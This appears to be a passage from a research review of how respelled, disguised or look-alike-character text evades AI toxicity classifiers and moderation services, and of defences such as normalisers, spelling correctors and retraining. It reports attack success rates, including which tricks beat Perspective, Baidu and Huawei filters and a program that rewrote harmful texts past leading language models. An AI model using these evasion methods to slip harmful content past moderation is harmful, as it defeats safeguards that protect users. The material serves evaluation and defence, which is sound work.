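No published test seems to give a success rate for human-written perturbations against the large language models that companies used for moderation in 2026. MulTypo tests models that are small by 2026 standards, and its tasks don't include moderation. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) tests newer models than BERT, but on writing code and solving mathematics problems.

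*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* comes closer to real use because it includes 144 disguised reviews that people had posted on platforms such as Agoda and Google Maps. Language models were marginally worse at restoring these reviews to standard spelling than at restoring the researchers' rule-made examples. Models trained on the rule-made examples did better on the real reviews than models without that training, so the rules captured some of what people do. But the test was small, and restoring a text is a different task from deciding whether it is toxic.

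People restored 500 of the rule-made texts much better than a version of Qwen2.5 trained for the task. They scored 45.81 points higher on a measure of how many short runs of characters match the correct text, and 17.75 points higher on a measure of similarity in meaning. The smaller gap in meaning suggests that the model often recovered the general sense without the exact words. A moderation model may need only the general sense, so the first gap probably overstates how much a disguise would help someone evade moderation.

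Tests of moderation tend to use alterations made by programs. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited the filter on the streaming site Twitch with 50 offensive fragments, which the researchers chose by hand and had the language model GPT-4o respell. The kinds of change resemble those people make, such as added punctuation and spellings that keep the sound. But GPT-4o's respellings may still differ from what Twitch users write, and the researchers' instructions set the proportion of each kind.

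Two studies from 2026 suggest that newer models haven't solved the general problem. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) found that text people readily recognise as harmful can get past widely used moderation systems. In *EvoHarmBench* (2026), a program that repeatedly rewrote harmful texts got readable versions past leading language models 80.3 per cent of the time on average. Neither study measures how often users' own spelling changes get past newer models, because the texts didn't come from users and the changes go beyond the spelling of single words.

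A tester could run a current model on *NoisyHate* and a set of harmless sentences altered in the same ways in an afternoon. The results could be misleading, because the first version of *NoisyHate* appeared in 2023 and newer models may have seen its sentences during training. Testing on respellings collected after a model's training ended would avoid this problem and cover newer spellings.

### What to report with a success rate

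Anyone comparing two success rates needs at least five other facts: where the altered forms came from, how the test chose among them, how many queries it made, which normalisers were active, and whether readers checked the texts. The next table sets them out for two of the results above:

| What to report | ANTHRO-beta | Perspective on *NoisyHate* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the forms | Human writing and TextBugger's rules | Human writing |
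| Choice of forms | A search for the most damaging | One important word per text; rarer kinds oversampled |
| Queries | Not reported | One for each version of a text |
| Normalisers | Accents, homoglyphs and spelling | None added by the testers |
| Reader check | Comparison with TextBugger on a sample | Workers' judgements decided which sentences stayed |
| Success rate | 83% on BERT, 91% on RoBERTa | 17% |

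The missing query count matters because a greedy search can need many queries. For a 50-word comment, trying ten spellings for each of five words takes 101 queries (one for the original, 50 to score the words and 50 to test the spellings). An ordinary user would make far fewer. A tester can report the success rate after one, five and 100 queries, so readers can pick the figure that fits the attacker they are worried about. For a transfer attack, the tester should count queries to the attacker's own model separately.

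The tester should report which website the spellings came from and the date, how many people must have used a spelling for it to be included, and any limit on edits. The tester should also report the share of words altered and whether the test targets important words or picks them at random. It is also worth stating when no normaliser was added, because some models, including this version of BERT, change the text themselves.

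The tester should also say whether texts that failed the reader check still count as successes. If an attack flips 80 per cent of texts and readers find that a quarter of those have changed meaning, only 60 per cent of all texts are valid successes. The tester can estimate this share by checking a random sample of the flipped texts. The tester needs to draw the sample after the attack because the search selects spellings that change the classifier's answer, and spellings that change the meaning often change the answer too.

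A report can describe the attack and its result in a few sentences, as in this example with invented figures: "The test used spellings that at least 50 people had written in comments on the site in 2026. It altered one insult in each of 900 comments, drawing spellings in proportion to their frequency. The simulated sender had five attempts and learned only whether each one passed. The classifier converted text to lower case but did no other normalisation. It caught 92 per cent of the comments before the attack and 66 per cent after it, once readers had removed altered texts whose meaning had changed. It also wrongly flagged 3 per cent of 900 harmless comments with the same kinds of respelling."

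## Cleaning altered text and retraining the classifier

A website whose classifier misses respelled insults can clean the text before classifying it, or retrain the classifier on altered text. Both approaches work best against the changes their designers anticipated, so which defence appears to work better depends largely on the changes used in the test.

### Accents and look-alike characters

Software can easily remove accents because Unicode can store "é" as a plain "e" followed by a separate accent mark. It splits accented letters this way and deletes the marks. A few letters, such as "ø", have no split form and stay as they are. A homoglyph normaliser uses a table to replace each unusual character with the plain letter it resembles.

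Le and colleagues first ran each attack without extra normalisers, then added accent removal, homoglyph mapping and the spelling corrector NeuSpell, one after another. The table gives success rates as percentages, averaged over their three datasets. BERT has no figure for accent removal alone because it already strips accents.

| Attack | Target | None added | Accents | Accents and homoglyphs | All three |
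|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | RoBERTa | 100 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| DeepWordBug | RoBERTa | 44 | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| TextBugger | RoBERTa | 79 | 79 | 81 | 64 |
| ANTHRO | RoBERTa | 85 | 85 | 87 | 84 |
| VIPER | BERT | 7 | – | 6 | 11 |
| DeepWordBug | BERT | 58 | – | 4 | 2 |
| TextBugger | BERT | 83 | – | 81 | 69 |
| ANTHRO | BERT | 75 | – | 75 | 63 |

The first two normalisers nearly stop VIPER and DeepWordBug because they reverse the rules those attacks use. This result applies only to the versions tested here, since the original DeepWordBug uses ordinary letters. TextBugger and ANTHRO lose almost no effectiveness until the spelling corrector is added.

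Homoglyph mapping can also damage ordinary text, for example by turning some of the letters in a Russian comment into Latin ones. It is safer to convert only words that mix alphabets, such as "dirtу" with a Cyrillic last letter. That rule would miss words written entirely in homoglyphs, which Cooper and colleagues also found on Twitter.

Commercial services appear to use similar cleaning steps. Wang and colleagues took abusive texts that each service had flagged, altered them, and counted how many the service then missed. They tested Perspective in English and the services of two Chinese companies, Baidu and Huawei, in Chinese:

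| Change | Perspective | Baidu | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a character from the same language | 72.7% | 12.1% | 56.2% |
| Insert a punctuation mark | 57.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Insert a space | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Use look-alike characters | 19.4% | 28.0% | 75.9% |

Huawei's filter looks almost perfect when tested only with inserted punctuation, but it missed three-quarters of the texts altered with look-alike characters. Baidu has a patent on a method that removes unusual symbols and converts decorative characters to ordinary ones, which is consistent with its zeros. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a Chinese filter can probably delete every space without losing much, whereas an English filter that did so would run all the words together.

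### Spelling correction

A spelling corrector has a harder job because it must guess which word the writer meant. One widely used program, pyspellchecker, considers the dictionary words within a set number of edits of the string *w* (two by default) and picks the word *c* with the highest value of

$$P(c)\,P(w\mid c)$$

Here *P*(*c*) is how common the word is, and *P*(*w* | *c*) is the probability that someone who means *c* types *w*. NeuSpell uses neural networks that read the whole sentence. According to Le and colleagues, it relies on a fixed list of common misspellings or on misspellings generated by randomly rearranging characters.

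Adding NeuSpell cut TextBugger's success rate by 14.7 percentage points and ANTHRO's by 7.5, averaged over BERT and RoBERTa. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of human-written spellings, which a corrector built on fixed rules can't anticipate. The results for each model don't fit this explanation well. The difference comes entirely from RoBERTa, where NeuSpell cut TextBugger's rate by 17.7 points and ANTHRO's by 2.7. On BERT, the cuts were 11.7 and 12.3 points.

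Capital letters are a more likely cause, since RoBERTa distinguishes them and this version of BERT does not. NeuSpell may repair human misspellings about as well as it repairs TextBugger's but leave odd capitals in place. If so, converting the text to lower case would close much of the gap.

Even with all three normalisers, both attacks succeed against BERT on more than 60 per cent of texts. The search keeps trying spellings, so it needs only one that NeuSpell fails to repair. If a corrector independently repairs each spelling three-quarters of the time, at least one of ten spellings will survive in 94 per cent of cases. The attack will succeed less often than that, because the surviving spelling must also fool the classifier. Still, correction helps much more against someone who posts once than against someone who keeps trying.

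Ye and colleagues measured how often four correctors restored the standard spelling in *NoisyHate*, whose altered words all come from human writing. "Google" here means the "Did you mean" suggestions in Google Search:

| Kind of change | Google | Bing | pyspellchecker | NeuSpell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters (stuppppid) | 69.8% | 40.6% | 54.4% | 29.4% |
| Missing letters (stupd) | 75.1% | 53.3% | 48.0% | 55.0% |
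| Special characters (5tupid) | 32.2% | 42.6% | 80.9% | 44.8% |
| Mixed capitals (sTuPId) | 93.4% | 94.3% | 94.8% | 86.7% |
| Capitals that add a meaning (democRATs) | 95.4% | 96.3% | 95.4% | 93.1% |
| Overall | 75.5% | 63.3% | 72.8% | 58.3% |

Google fails most often on words with special characters, and pyspellchecker fails least often. "5tupid" is only one edit from "stupid", and pyspellchecker returns its best guess even when that guess is unlikely. Ye and colleagues suggest that the other tools leave a word unchanged when their confidence is low. Leaving words unchanged makes sense in a search box, where a strange string may be a product code, but it is less useful in a filter.

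Stretched words cause a different problem because they can take many edits to correct. "Stuppppid" is three edits from "stupid", which is beyond pyspellchecker's default limit, and writers can always add more letters. Google does best on these words, possibly because its suggestions draw on what people type into the search box. A filter could shorten long runs of a letter before correcting the word, but "goood" could be a stretched form of either "good" or "god".

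A word with missing letters often has several plausible corrections. "Diry" is one edit from "dirty", "diary" and "dairy", and a program that looks at one word at a time can't use the rest of "The floor was diry" to choose between them.

The high scores for capitals mean little because Ye and colleagues converted each result to lower case before checking it. A program that made no corrections would have scored 100 per cent on words like "sTuPId". NeuSpell scored 86.7 per cent, which suggests that it sometimes changed words that needed no correction. Without the two rows for capitals, the tools average between 43 and 61 per cent.

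The ranking also depends on how common each kind of change is. Google comes first overall, but pyspellchecker would lead by 74.7 to 73.2 per cent if all five kinds were equally common. Since the researchers deliberately sampled the rarer kinds more often, neither ranking shows which tool would work better on real comments.

### What cleaning removes

Converting "democRATs" to "democrats" removes the insult along with the odd capitals. If the full sentence becomes "The democrats are at it again", the classifier's input no longer shows that the writer called them rats. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that lower-casing can make a word less toxic. Removing accents can also change meaning, as when the German "schön" (beautiful) becomes "schon" (already).

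A language model that rewrites the whole text can introduce errors that are harder to spot. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* presents KOTOX, a dataset of disguised Korean sentences, and examines the mistakes of a Qwen2.5 model trained on it to restore standard spelling. Disguised characters remained in only 1 per cent of its outputs. When the model couldn't recover the original, it usually wrote fluent Korean with invented content. A classifier would then judge content that wasn't in the original, and a moderator couldn't detect the error from the spelling.

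One safeguard is to score both the original and the cleaned text and act on the higher score. At the same threshold, this catches every toxic comment the classifier would catch in either version, but it also keeps every false alarm from both. If the classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless comments in each version, it will wrongly flag between 2 and 4 per cent when it uses both.

### ANTHRO's two defences

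Le and colleagues also built two classifiers meant to handle altered text directly. The first is a small neural network that takes each word's SOUNDEX++ code as input instead of its spelling, so "dirty" and "dirrrty" are the same input. The second is a BERT model retrained on equal numbers of original and altered examples. The researchers took the altered spellings from their separate corpus of 34 million news comments, because a real defender wouldn't have the attacker's list.

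The table gives attack success rates in per cent on the toxic comments and the cyberbullying texts:

| Classifier | ANTHRO, toxic | ANTHRO, bullying | ANTHRO-beta, toxic | ANTHRO-beta, bullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72 | 71 | 82 | 88 |
| BERT with three normalisers | 65 | 60 | 85 | 84 |
| BERT retrained on altered text | 41 | 35 | 72 | 67 |
| Sound-based classifier | 14 | 15 | 86 | 92 |

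A tester who ran only ANTHRO would choose the sound-based classifier, which does worst against ANTHRO-beta. ANTHRO-beta adds TextBugger's rule-generated spellings, and many of these, such as "drity" for "dirty", change the word's sound code.

The sound-based classifier's success against ANTHRO is largely a result of the test's design. ANTHRO replaces a word only with strings that share its sound code, so a classifier that reads the same codes should receive the same input before and after the attack. ANTHRO still had some success, which is more surprising. The classifier may have used a finer version of the code than the attack did.

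Reading by sound probably also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary text, since words with different meanings can share a code. Le and colleagues don't report this classifier's accuracy before the attack, and the success rate alone doesn't show it.

The retrained BERT is the better choice for anyone who expects both kinds of spelling, though ANTHRO-beta still fools it on about 70 per cent of texts. It did much better in an average-case test that used random human-written replacements. Its precision stayed fairly steady, while Perspective's fell. Retraining may therefore be enough for the respellings people happen to use, but it doesn't stop someone who searches for a spelling that fools the classifier.

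### Retraining on rules

A good score after retraining can mean that a classifier has learned to cope with altered text, or only that it has seen the test's alterations before. These are the main tests of retrained classifiers:

| Test | Source of the altered forms | What the classifier had seen |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues' BERT against ANTHRO | People | Probably many of the same spellings |
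| MTTM | Rules based on real messages | The same rules and target words |
| KOTOX | Rules based on real reviews | The same rules |
| *ContiGuard* on its own data | Rules | The same kinds of change |
| *ContiGuard* on *NoisyHate* | People | Rule-made versions of similar changes |

Le and colleagues kept their two corpora separate, but more than half of ANTHRO's spellings of offensive words also appeared in the news comments. The test would be stricter if they reported separate success rates for spellings in the training data and spellings outside it.

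Wang and colleagues report the largest improvement. They trained BERT to detect abusive tweets, used their MTTM program to find 300 altered texts that fooled it, and trained it again with those texts added. These are the error rates for some of the changes, before and after:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Inserted space | 71.3% | 2.0% |
| Masked character | 43.9% | 2.5% |
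| Swapped characters | 45.6% | 3.0% |
| Word that sounds similar | 62.5% | 3.1% |
| Switch to another language | 76.2% | 5.9% |
| Two kinds of change combined | 81.4% | 3.5% |

Accuracy on the original test set fell only slightly, from 91.5 to 91.2 per cent. But MTTM alters only 20 target words in each collection, and its look-alike rule always gives a word the same new form. The classifier could therefore reach zero errors on look-alikes by learning about 20 strings. Wang and colleagues based their rules on real messages, but they didn't test the retrained classifier on respellings that people had written.

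All 300 added texts were toxic, so the classifier may also have learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of abuse. It could then flag "The floor was d1rty" and still score well, because the altered texts in the test were all toxic and the ordinary test set would contain few such spellings. Adding harmless texts with the same alterations to both the training data and the test would show whether this happened.

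KOTOX includes harmless altered sentences. Experts in Korean linguistics studied disguised reviews from sites such as Agoda, Google Maps and Booking.com, and wrote 17 rules to reproduce the disguises. Some rules replace sounds or use look-alike characters, while others move syllables, change the spacing or add emoji. The researchers started with 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences and altered each pair once each with two, three and four rules, producing 6,882 altered pairs.

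They trained three existing toxicity classifiers on the original sentences, the altered ones or both. These are the F1 scores on altered sentences:

| Classifier | Trained on original text | Trained on altered text | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 65.9 | 71.7 | 71.3 |
| RoBERTa | 70.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |
| XLM-R | 53.7 | 89.6 | 88.1 |

Training on altered text added between 6 and 36 points. The paper's table shows gains of 33 to 51 points, but it compares the results with classifiers that had no training on this dataset. HateBERT learned mostly from English, so much of its gain over that starting point comes from learning to recognize toxic Korean in general. All three classifiers also did slightly better on unaltered sentences after training on altered ones.

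HateBERT made the most errors on sentences with added symbols and emoji (36 per cent) and the fewest on sentences with sound-based changes (27 per cent). But added symbols were the easiest change for the restoration model to undo, so a filter for Korean could strip symbols first and leave the sound-based changes to the retrained classifier. It would also need to keep the original text, since an emoji can be part of the insult.

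The classification test uses the same 17 rules as the training data. The researchers tested only restoration on their 144 disguised reviews from real users, which could also have shown whether the gains carry over to human writing.

### Learning new alterations in sequence

Users keep changing their methods to get past filters, so *ContiGuard* trains a BERT-based detector on nine kinds of change, one after another, with 2,584 training texts for each. Seven of these changes alter words or phrases, for example by repeating letters or using abbreviations. The other two add distracting words or a false claim of authority around the text.

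A toxicity detector trained on only one kind of change did well on that kind but was often no better than chance on the others. Training on each kind in turn can make the detector less accurate on earlier kinds. *ContiGuard* reduces this loss by mixing a few old examples into each new round and penalising changes in how the detector represents them. It also uses a language model to generate possible meanings of the altered text and identify any signs of toxicity, then combines the output with the text. Further training steps strengthen the features that separate toxic from harmless text.

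After all nine rounds, *ContiGuard*'s accuracy averaged 86.5 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent for plain training in sequence and 85.9 per cent for a detector trained on all nine kinds together. Much of the gain over plain training came from the language model, since accuracy was only 82.0 per cent without it. The detector trained on everything at once seems not to have used a language model, and if so, the comparison doesn't show that learning in sequence is better. A website that can retrain on all its data should probably still do so.

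The nine-round test measures how well the detector learns a new change once someone has collected and labelled examples of it, not how well it performs in the days before that, when a new respelling does the most damage. That period could be fairly short, because the detector still performed well with 20 per cent of the training data, or about 520 texts per kind of change. Training on that much took about nine minutes.

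In *ContiGuard*'s tests on the same altered texts, Perspective scored 64.7 per cent and eight other detectors scored lower. That comparison favours *ContiGuard*, because the researchers built the dataset from altered texts that had already got past existing detectors. They altered harmless texts in the same way as toxic ones, so a detector couldn't do well just by flagging odd spelling.

The test on *NoisyHate* is the most relevant to real respellings. The detector had trained only on rule-made changes, yet it scored higher on these human spellings than on its own test data, and well above the previous best of 67.2 per cent. This is good evidence that training on rule-made changes can help with human ones. The detector did better still on *NoisyHate* with 20 to 60 per cent of its training data, which the researchers attribute to people making milder changes than their rules do.

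However, *NoisyHate* has no harmless sentences, so part of the gain could come from flagging more text of any kind. It also includes words changed only in capitalization, which would make no difference to a version of BERT that ignores case.

### When published attacks stop working

Defences change too, and an attack that worked when researchers published it may fail a few years later. In 2022 Ye and colleagues sent four altered comments from earlier papers to Perspective again:

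| Change | Unaltered, as published | Altered, as published | Altered, in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled letter in an insult ("idiiot") | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Dot inside an insult | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Accent and Greek letter in a politician's name | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| One letter replaced in a swear word | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two of the four comments come from Hosseini and colleagues' 2017 tests. All four would count as toxic in 2022 at a threshold of 0.5, so a tester who reused them would conclude that Perspective had solved the problem.

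The 0.88 for "idiiot" is higher than the original score for the correctly spelled comment, so Perspective may have started scoring such comments higher regardless of spelling. Scores from 2022 for the unaltered comments would have shown how much of the rise came from better handling of respelled words.

These four strings had largely stopped working by 2022, but the rules behind them still worked. In *ContiGuard*'s later test, Perspective's accuracy was about 87 per cent on ordinary text, 70.5 per cent on text with swapped letters and 64.6 per cent on text with repeated letters. The researchers selected hard examples, which exaggerates the drop, but doubled letters evidently still caused errors. A tester should therefore generate new spellings for each test, even when using an old rule.

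Perspective API closes at the end of 2026, which leaves little time to repeat these checks. Its team planned to handle requests for access only until February 2026 and does not directly help users move to another service. Websites that rely on it will have to test their replacement from scratch, because a new classifier may split words and treat capitals differently, and may fail on different respellings.
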